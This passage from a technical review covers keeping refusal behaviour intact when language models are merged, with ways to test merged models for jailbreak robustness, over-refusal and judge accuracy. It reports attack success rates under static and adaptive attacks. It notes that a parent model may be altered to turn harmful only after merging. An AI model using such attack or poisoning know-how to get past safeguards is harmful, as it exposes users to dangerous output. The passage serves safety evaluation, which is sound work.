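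The search can only find refusals that some parent already has, so it needs at least one well-aligned parent that uses the same chat template as the others. Even then the recovery can be partial, and the merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH-2 ended up only about halfway between its parents in safety. The safety examples are all harmful requests paired with refusals, so a candidate that refuses too much loses points only if it also does worse on the expert questions. Adding harmless requests that sound dangerous, paired with helpful answers, would be a sensible extension, but Hammoud and colleagues don't test it.

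### Removing the part of a change that lies along safety directions

Ma and colleagues propose SubSafe-Merge, which needs no safety examples. It first estimates, for each layer, a few directions in which the aligned base's weights differ from those of a counterpart that no longer refuses. It then removes the part of a parent's task vector that lies along these directions and adds only the rest:

θ = θ_base + λ(τ − Pτ)

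Pτ is the part of τ along the estimated directions. If the loss of refusal lies mostly in Pτ and the parent's skill mostly outside it, the merge keeps both the skill and the base's refusals. Ma and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at λ = 0.6. The unmerged base has an attack success rate of 19.5% in the static test and 48% in an adaptive one.

| Added parent | Share of the squared length of τ along the safety directions | Static attack success, plain merge → projected, % | Adaptive attack success, plain merge → projected, % |
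|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe parent used to estimate the directions | 99% | 46 → 18 | 54 → 36 |
| Parent made unsafe by further training | 0.1% | 47 → 45 | 62 → 60 |
| Harmless adapter trained on Alpaca | 3.4% | 28 → 29 | 52 → 42 |

The method worked on the first parent but failed on the second, which was just as unsafe but whose weights had changed in other directions. A small Pτ therefore does not indicate that a parent is safe. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that testing the parent on harmful requests is a more sensitive check.

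The success with the first parent is also less useful than it looks, because the merged model was almost identical to the base. The safety directions accounted for 99% of the squared length of the parent's task vector, so the projection left a change only about 8% as long as the original. The merged model scored 0.80 on GSM8K, the same as the base, so the score shows no skill gained from the parent. The projection would be valuable for a parent with both a real skill and this kind of refusal loss, but the reported results include no such parent.

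The same problem affects the comparison with lowering λ. Reducing λ from 0.6 to 0.2 in the plain merge lowered attack success to about 26%, compared with 18% for projection, with the same mathematics score. However, leaving the parent out altogether gives 19.5%, with no loss on anything that the study measured. Lowering λ shrinks every harmful change, including those outside the estimated directions, but it also weakens the skill. A reasonable order is to test the parent, drop it if it is unsafe and replaceable, and otherwise compare projection with several lower values of λ.

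SubSafe-Merge is the only method so far with adaptive results. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same kind of unsafe parent, projection lowered attack success from 31% to 18% in the static test and from 34% to 16% in the adaptive one. On Mistral, it lowered the static rate from 59% to 48%, the base's level, but the adaptive rate fell only from 68% to 66%, compared with 50% for the base alone. Each adaptive figure is based on 50 requests. In the Alpaca row, the adaptive rate moved by 10 points although the projection had removed almost nothing, which gives an idea of the noise.

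Ma and colleagues also report that SafeMERGE did about as well as their own method, SubSafe-Merge, in a direct comparison. However, the version of SafeMERGE they ran resets whole layers whose changes lie along the safety directions. The original does nearly the opposite, blending layers whose changes have little in common with the alignment directions, so the comparison provides little evidence about SafeMERGE as Djuhera and colleagues describe it. High overlap is taken as a sign of safety in SafeMERGE but as a sign of risk in SubSafe-Merge. Overlap alone can't show which reading is right, because it doesn't distinguish a change that strengthens refusal from one that removes it.

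### Penalising movement during the merge

AlignMerge turns the merge into an optimisation problem. Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, start from an aligned base and look for the change δ that minimises three terms together:

L = L_geo + a L_align + b L_budget

L_geo grows as δ moves away from the experts' task vectors. L_align penalises movement in directions where small changes strongly affect aligned behaviour. L_budget applies only if a measure of alignment falls below a chosen minimum. This measure is an index of how cleanly the model's internal activations separate safe from unsafe prompts.

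The formulas are less exotic than the geometry suggests. L_geo measures the distance to all the experts with the same sensitivity matrix, so its minimum on its own is simply the weighted average of their task vectors. Adding L_align shrinks that average where alignment is sensitive. If the budget term is inactive and the directions are independent, the solution in one direction is

δ = [g / (g + a f)] · τ_avg

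where g is how sensitive the model's output is in that direction, f is how sensitive alignment is, and τ_avg is the average change. With f = g and a = 2, the merge keeps a third of the change. Where f is zero, it keeps all of it. SubSafe-Merge removes a change along its safety directions completely, while AlignMerge reduces it by degrees.

Roy and colleagues report better alignment than TIES, SafeMERGE and other methods across five model families, with usefulness at least equal to the best expert's. Their main measures are the activation index, toxicity and ratings by a language model. The activation index is part of what the method optimises, so an improvement there is expected and isn't independent evidence of safer answers. The comparison with "MergeAlign" is unclear because Roy and colleagues give that name to Hammoud and colleagues' method of adding safety data. Their method also takes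 more computation than the other merges, since estimating the sensitivities means running data through the model and computing gradients.

LED-Merging (2025), short for location, election and disjoint, similarly aims to reduce conflicts between safety and usefulness when models are merged. Ma and colleagues list it among the safety-aware methods whose evidence comes from static tests on few models or skills, so its resistance to adaptive attacks is an open question.

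### Whether training on safety data would do as well

A developer who has safety data could also use it for ordinary training, and the comparisons so far don't show whether that or merging works better. Thakkar and colleagues' merge was much safer than their expert after ORPO, but ORPO used only 7,000 preference pairs, while the merge drew on everything Meta had done to align Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Better training also narrowed the gap. Updating all the weights instead of a small adapter raised safe answers on BeaverTails from 81.5% to 89.6%, and a dataset with more informative answers raised them to 86.1% with the adapter. The result is good evidence for merging as a way to borrow a strong developer's alignment when the data behind it is not public, but it doesn't show that merging beats training on equal data.

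SafeMERGE gives a closer comparison of merging and mixing in safety data, because the reference adapter and the mixed-data adapter used examples from the same collection. On the mathematics task, the two methods gave the same rate of harmful answers for Llama-2, but mixing gave a rate 2.4 to 5.5 percentage points higher for the other three models. On a medical task, Llama-2's rate was 12.2% with mixed data, 8.1% with SafeMERGE and 12.5% without any safety data. The 2,500 safety examples were equivalent to at most 1.2% of the medical dataset, compared with 28% of the mathematics one. On both tasks, harmful answers were still falling as the number of safety examples rose from 1,000 to 2,500, so a larger share of safety data might have closed the gap. A practical advantage of merging is that the reference adapter needs training only once, whereas mixing data requires a new training run for every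 task.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compare mixing data with merging models more broadly in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, looking at helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Mixing data trains one model on examples of all three. Merging trains a separate model for each quality and combines them, so it also uses safety data. They tested 12 merging methods and three ways of mixing data, with ten preference datasets and two model families, and concluded that merging was better. Their own merging method, RESM, improved on data mixing by 2% to 5% and on other merging methods by 1% to 3%.

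These gains are in the balance of the three qualities, so they don't show how much harmlessness alone improved. They are also small enough for data quality and training settings to matter as much as the choice between mixing and merging.

RESM splits each layer's changes into their main directions, gives more weight to parents with unusually large changes, and keeps a number of directions that depends on the layer:

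k = d(0.2 + 0.6Ω)

Here d is the width of the layer and Ω is the share of weight changes smaller than 0.1. Most changes in ordinary fine-tunes are below 0.002, so Ω would be close to 1 in every layer and k would be about 80% of d. With that default, the rule would adapt very little to the layer, and any gain would have to come mainly from the weighting.

The choice therefore depends mostly on what the developer has. A developer with the task data, good safety data and the means to train should first try training on a mix of the two, and can also average the weights back toward the original model with little extra compute. Someone who has only finished models can't retrain this way, and merging in refusal behavior from an aligned base or counterpart may be the only practical repair.

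## Testing a merged model before release

Nobody can tell from a recipe alone whether a merge has kept its parents' safety training, even if the recipe includes one of the repairs above. The finished model needs testing, and its scores mean little unless they are compared with its parents' scores. Much of the general advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, applies to merges, but the guide does not cover refusal testing.

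### The order of the tests

1. Choose the prompts and fix everything else that affects the answers: the chat template, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and the decoding settings, which control how the program picks each token. Decide before seeing any results how large a rise in harmful answers would stop the release.

2. Run the base model and compare its scores with those its developer published. A large gap suggests a wrong chat template, heavily rounded weights or a software fault, any of which would distort all the later results too.

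3. Run every parent on the same prompts. If the parents use different templates, run each one in its own template and again in the template chosen for the merged model. If an aligned parent refuses less often in the second, the template accounts for part of the loss. Someone may have altered a parent from an unknown source so that it causes harm only after merging, so passing these tests alone does not clear it.

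4. Run the merged model on the same prompts. Compare it with the aligned model that people would otherwise use, which is the base if the base is aligned and the aligned parent if the base is only pretrained.

5. Run an adaptive test, which adjusts the requests to the model, on both the merged model and that aligned model. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, this took about three hours for 50 requests on one graphics card, while a static test of 400 requests took minutes. It therefore makes sense to run the static test first and drop the merges that fail it.

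6. Repeat the tests after any change to a merge weight or a random seed. A copy of the model rounded to four bits needs its own tests too.

Decoding settings matter because models often choose their words partly at random. Temperature sets the amount of randomness, and at zero the program always takes the most likely token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four models 876 harmful requests, running each request at four temperatures with five random seeds per temperature. A judge model classed every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one verdict over the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% received more than one, which Larsen attributes to small calculation differences on graphics cards and to inconsistent judging.

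One answer per request is nearly enough at temperature zero. A single answer from Llama-3.1-8B matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at that temperature, but only 90.3% of the time at 1.0. Larsen recommends three answers per request at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Testing only at zero requires fewer answers, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since this changes the behaviour under test. A sensible compromise is to compare candidate merges at zero and test the chosen one again at its users' default temperature.

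### Capability, refusal and over-refusal together

A badly damaged merge can have a low attack success rate, so Ma and colleagues report a capability score beside every safety score. Training can cause a similar problem. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, a 2026 paper on training models to refuse, one order of training gave high refusal rates but substantially reduced general ability.

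A merged model also needs to be tested on harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses two sets of these, XSTest-Safe and OKTest, alongside harmful requests. Comparing results on both kinds of request helps to distinguish faults that look alike on a single score.

| Capability | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the parents' | More harmful answers than the aligned model gives | Answered | Lost refusal training |
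| Close to the parents' | Refused | Refused more often than by the aligned model | Over-refusal |
| Much lower | Few harmful answers, many garbled ones | Many garbled answers | General damage |
| Much lower | Refused | Refused | Over-refusal, damage or both |

To use this table, the tester has to count refusals, harmful answers and unusable answers separately, and decide how to count partial answers. In Larsen's most detailed test of Llama-3.1-8B, 5.9% of answers complied fully and another 10.9% gave limited information with warnings, so the attack success rate is 5.9% or 16.8%, depending on whether partial answers count as successes. A merge meant to recognise or grade harm needs a separate test for that skill, since the Gemma merges of Choudhary and colleagues kept refusing after they had stopped giving usable grades.

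### What a static test misses

Several merges looked safe in the static SkillSafe-Bench results described in the section on refusal. Ma and colleagues then ran two harder tests on some of the same models. The adaptive test adjusted its prompts to each model, while the other put each request to every model in the same six wordings. The table gives attack success rates in percent for five aligned bases before and after merging with a mathematics parent at λ = 0.6.

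| | Static test | Adaptive test | Six fixed wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 24 | 48 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, merged | 10 | 28 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 20 | 22 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, merged | 6 | 12 | 22–24 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 2 | 0 | 64 |
| Gemma-2-9B, merged | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 8 | 20 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, merged | 14 | 10 | 70 |
| Phi-4-mini, base | 12 | 28 | 16 |
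| Phi-4-mini, merged | 14 | 32 | 14 |

The static figures for the first two bases come from the same 50 requests as the harder tests, while those for the other bases come from all 400. The range for the merged Llama model covers merges at several values of λ.

The Qwen2.5-7B and Llama merges had similar results in the static test, giving harmful answers to 10% and 6% of requests, respectively. In the adaptive test, the Qwen merge's rate rose to 28%. The Llama merge's rate rose only to 12%, an increase of three requests that could be due to chance. In a longer version of the adaptive test, the Qwen merge's rate reached 40%, while the Llama merge's stayed at 12%.

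Merging did not create most of these weaknesses. The Gemma merge went from 2% in the static test to 60% with the six wordings, but the unmerged base was already at 64%. The Qwen2.5-7B base also did worse than its merge in both harder tests. Someone who tested only the merged models would probably have blamed the merge and wasted time adjusting λ, when the fix is a different base or extra protection around the model. The increase from 54% to 70% for Qwen2.5-14B might be an effect of merging, but with 50 requests it could be noise.

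Different models look weak in the two harder tests. Gemma looks safe in the adaptive test and very unsafe with the six wordings, while Phi-4-mini does better with the wordings. Ma and colleagues think the short adaptive test worked poorly on some model families, and they don't use it to rank all the bases. In their test with several turns of conversation, the Qwen2.5-7B base gave harmful answers to only 20% of requests, but the model playing the tester was small. A low rate may therefore mean only that the test was weak. It is safer to use at least two kinds of harder test and give the most weight to the worst result.

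Ma and colleagues conclude that a model's safety in a static test doesn't predict its robustness. Their results support this for models that gave few harmful answers in the static test, so a low rate can't show that a merge is safe. A high rate can still rule a merge out, because Mistral gave harmful answers to about half of the requests in the static test and did no better in the adaptive one.

### How many requests a test needs

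The Llama merge at λ = 1 gave 5 harmful answers to 50 requests in the adaptive test. The observed rate is 10%, but another 50 requests of the same kind might give a different figure. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for yes/no scores on small tests, as does *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). For an observed rate p̂ from n requests, it is

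[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.10 and n = 50, this becomes (0.138 ± 0.092)/1.077, or about 4% to 21%. The same rate from 400 requests would give an interval of about 7% to 13%.

The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 2% to 18% here and fails when there are no harmful answers. The Gemma base gave none in 50 adaptive requests, for which the familiar formula gives an interval from 0% to 0% and the Wilson method gives one from 0% to about 7%. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from the familiar formula contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions.

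Comparing two models takes more requests than measuring one. Miller gives a formula for the number needed, which for one answer per request simplifies to

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² V/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a request. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. Suppose the true rate rises from 10% in the base to 15% in the merged model, so that δ = 0.05. If the models receive different requests, then

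V = 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2175

n = 7.85 × 0.2175/0.0025 ≈ 683 requests per model

If both models receive the same requests, their scores can be subtracted request by request. Models tend to fail on the same requests, and the subtraction cancels this shared variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, V falls to 0.110 and n to about 347, so HarmBench's 400 requests would be enough to detect this rise, but only if both models receive the same ones. With 50 shared requests and the same correlation, the rate would have to rise from 10% to about 25% for an equally good chance of detection. Small differences between adaptive results on 50 requests are therefore weak evidence that one merge is safer than another.

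A paired analysis looks at the requests on which two results disagree. For the Qwen2.5-7B merge, Ma and colleagues found eight requests that got a harmful answer only in the adaptive test and none that got one only in the static test. If either kind of disagreement were equally likely, the chance of such a one-sided split would be 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.8%. (The published rates imply a difference of nine requests, so the team may have judged one answer differently in the two analyses.)

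Adding new requests improves a test more than repeating the same ones. In Miller's example, where question difficulty varies evenly, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Six wordings of each of 50 requests also don't count as 300 independent requests. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, treating related questions as independent gave a standard error about a third of the correct size.

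The choice of requests can also bias the result. Ma and colleagues first used the requests at the top of the list instead of a random sample and measured a gap of about 25 points between static and adaptive results, a figure they later corrected. The final test needs its own requests, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items as a starting point. Reserving that share of HarmBench would provide only 80 to 120 requests, so a separate collection is a better source.

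Capability scores need error bars too. According to *evalci* (2026), a two-point difference in accuracy is often within the noise even on a benchmark with a few thousand questions.

### Whether the judge is right

The intervals above cover only the choice of requests and assume that every verdict is correct. In practice, a judge model usually decides which answers are harmful. Ma and colleagues, whose two judges were the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, compared the joint verdicts with their hand labels using Cohen's kappa:

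κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two-judge rule agreed with the hand labels 84% of the time, and chance would have produced about 53% agreement, so kappa was (0.84 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53) = 0.66.

Human labellers also disagree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested a judge on another set of unwanted behaviours and found a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and human labellers, and 0.76 between pairs of humans. A kappa of 0.66 is therefore usable, but the rate could still be substantially wrong.

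The hand labels marked 41 of the 100 answers as harmful. Together with the agreement figures, this implies that the two-judge rule missed 10 to 13 of those and wrongly flagged 3 to 6 of the 59 harmless ones. Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms but misses more harmful answers, which matters for safety. The rule also did worse here than the HarmBench classifier alone (kappa 0.78), because Llama Guard 3 agreed much less with the hand labels (0.42).

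A second judge therefore helps only if it is accurate. Testers should report each judge's rate as well as the combined rate, and have a person read the answers the judges disagree on. They should also check some answers that both judges passed, since disagreements won't reveal mistakes that both judges make.

The hand-labelled sample should include answers from the merged model and cover the subjects it will handle. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge that works well on HarmBench may therefore miss dangerous advice from a merge with a medical or financial parent.

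Judge errors don't always cancel when the same judge scores two models. Copyright requests had made the mathematics merges look safer than their bases. On those requests, Ma and colleagues' judges marked 21% of answers from the Qwen base and its merges as harmful, but the official copying check flagged none. Reporting results by type of request makes such errors easier to find.

### What to publish with the model

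The merge recipe is the easiest record to publish. Besides the parents and the merge settings, MergeKit's recipe file can hold the tokenizer and the chat template, as the documentation page *Tools for merging pre-trained large language models* describes. The tutorial Arcee AI's *How to Merge Llama3 Using MergeKit* includes a short program that writes a model card listing the parents and the full recipe. The same card is a natural place for the remaining records:

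- the exact version of the base and of every parent, since a developer can replace the files behind a model's name, and the source of each one
- the version of the merging program and, for DARE, the random seed
- the number of merges tried and the rule for choosing this one
- the test prompts or the name and version of the public set, with the chat template, system prompt, decoding settings and judges
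- the results for the base, every parent and the merged model on capability, harmful requests and harmless requests, with the number of prompts and an interval for each rate
- the kind of adaptive test and how long it ran, or a plain statement that nobody ran one.

The tester should also keep the full answers and the judges' verdicts, because a later reader may suspect a fault that doesn't show in the averages. Publishing all the answers to harmful requests could spread dangerous material. Ma and colleagues release a verdict for each request but leave out the models' answers. Others can repeat the paired comparisons and recalculate the intervals without seeing the harmful text.
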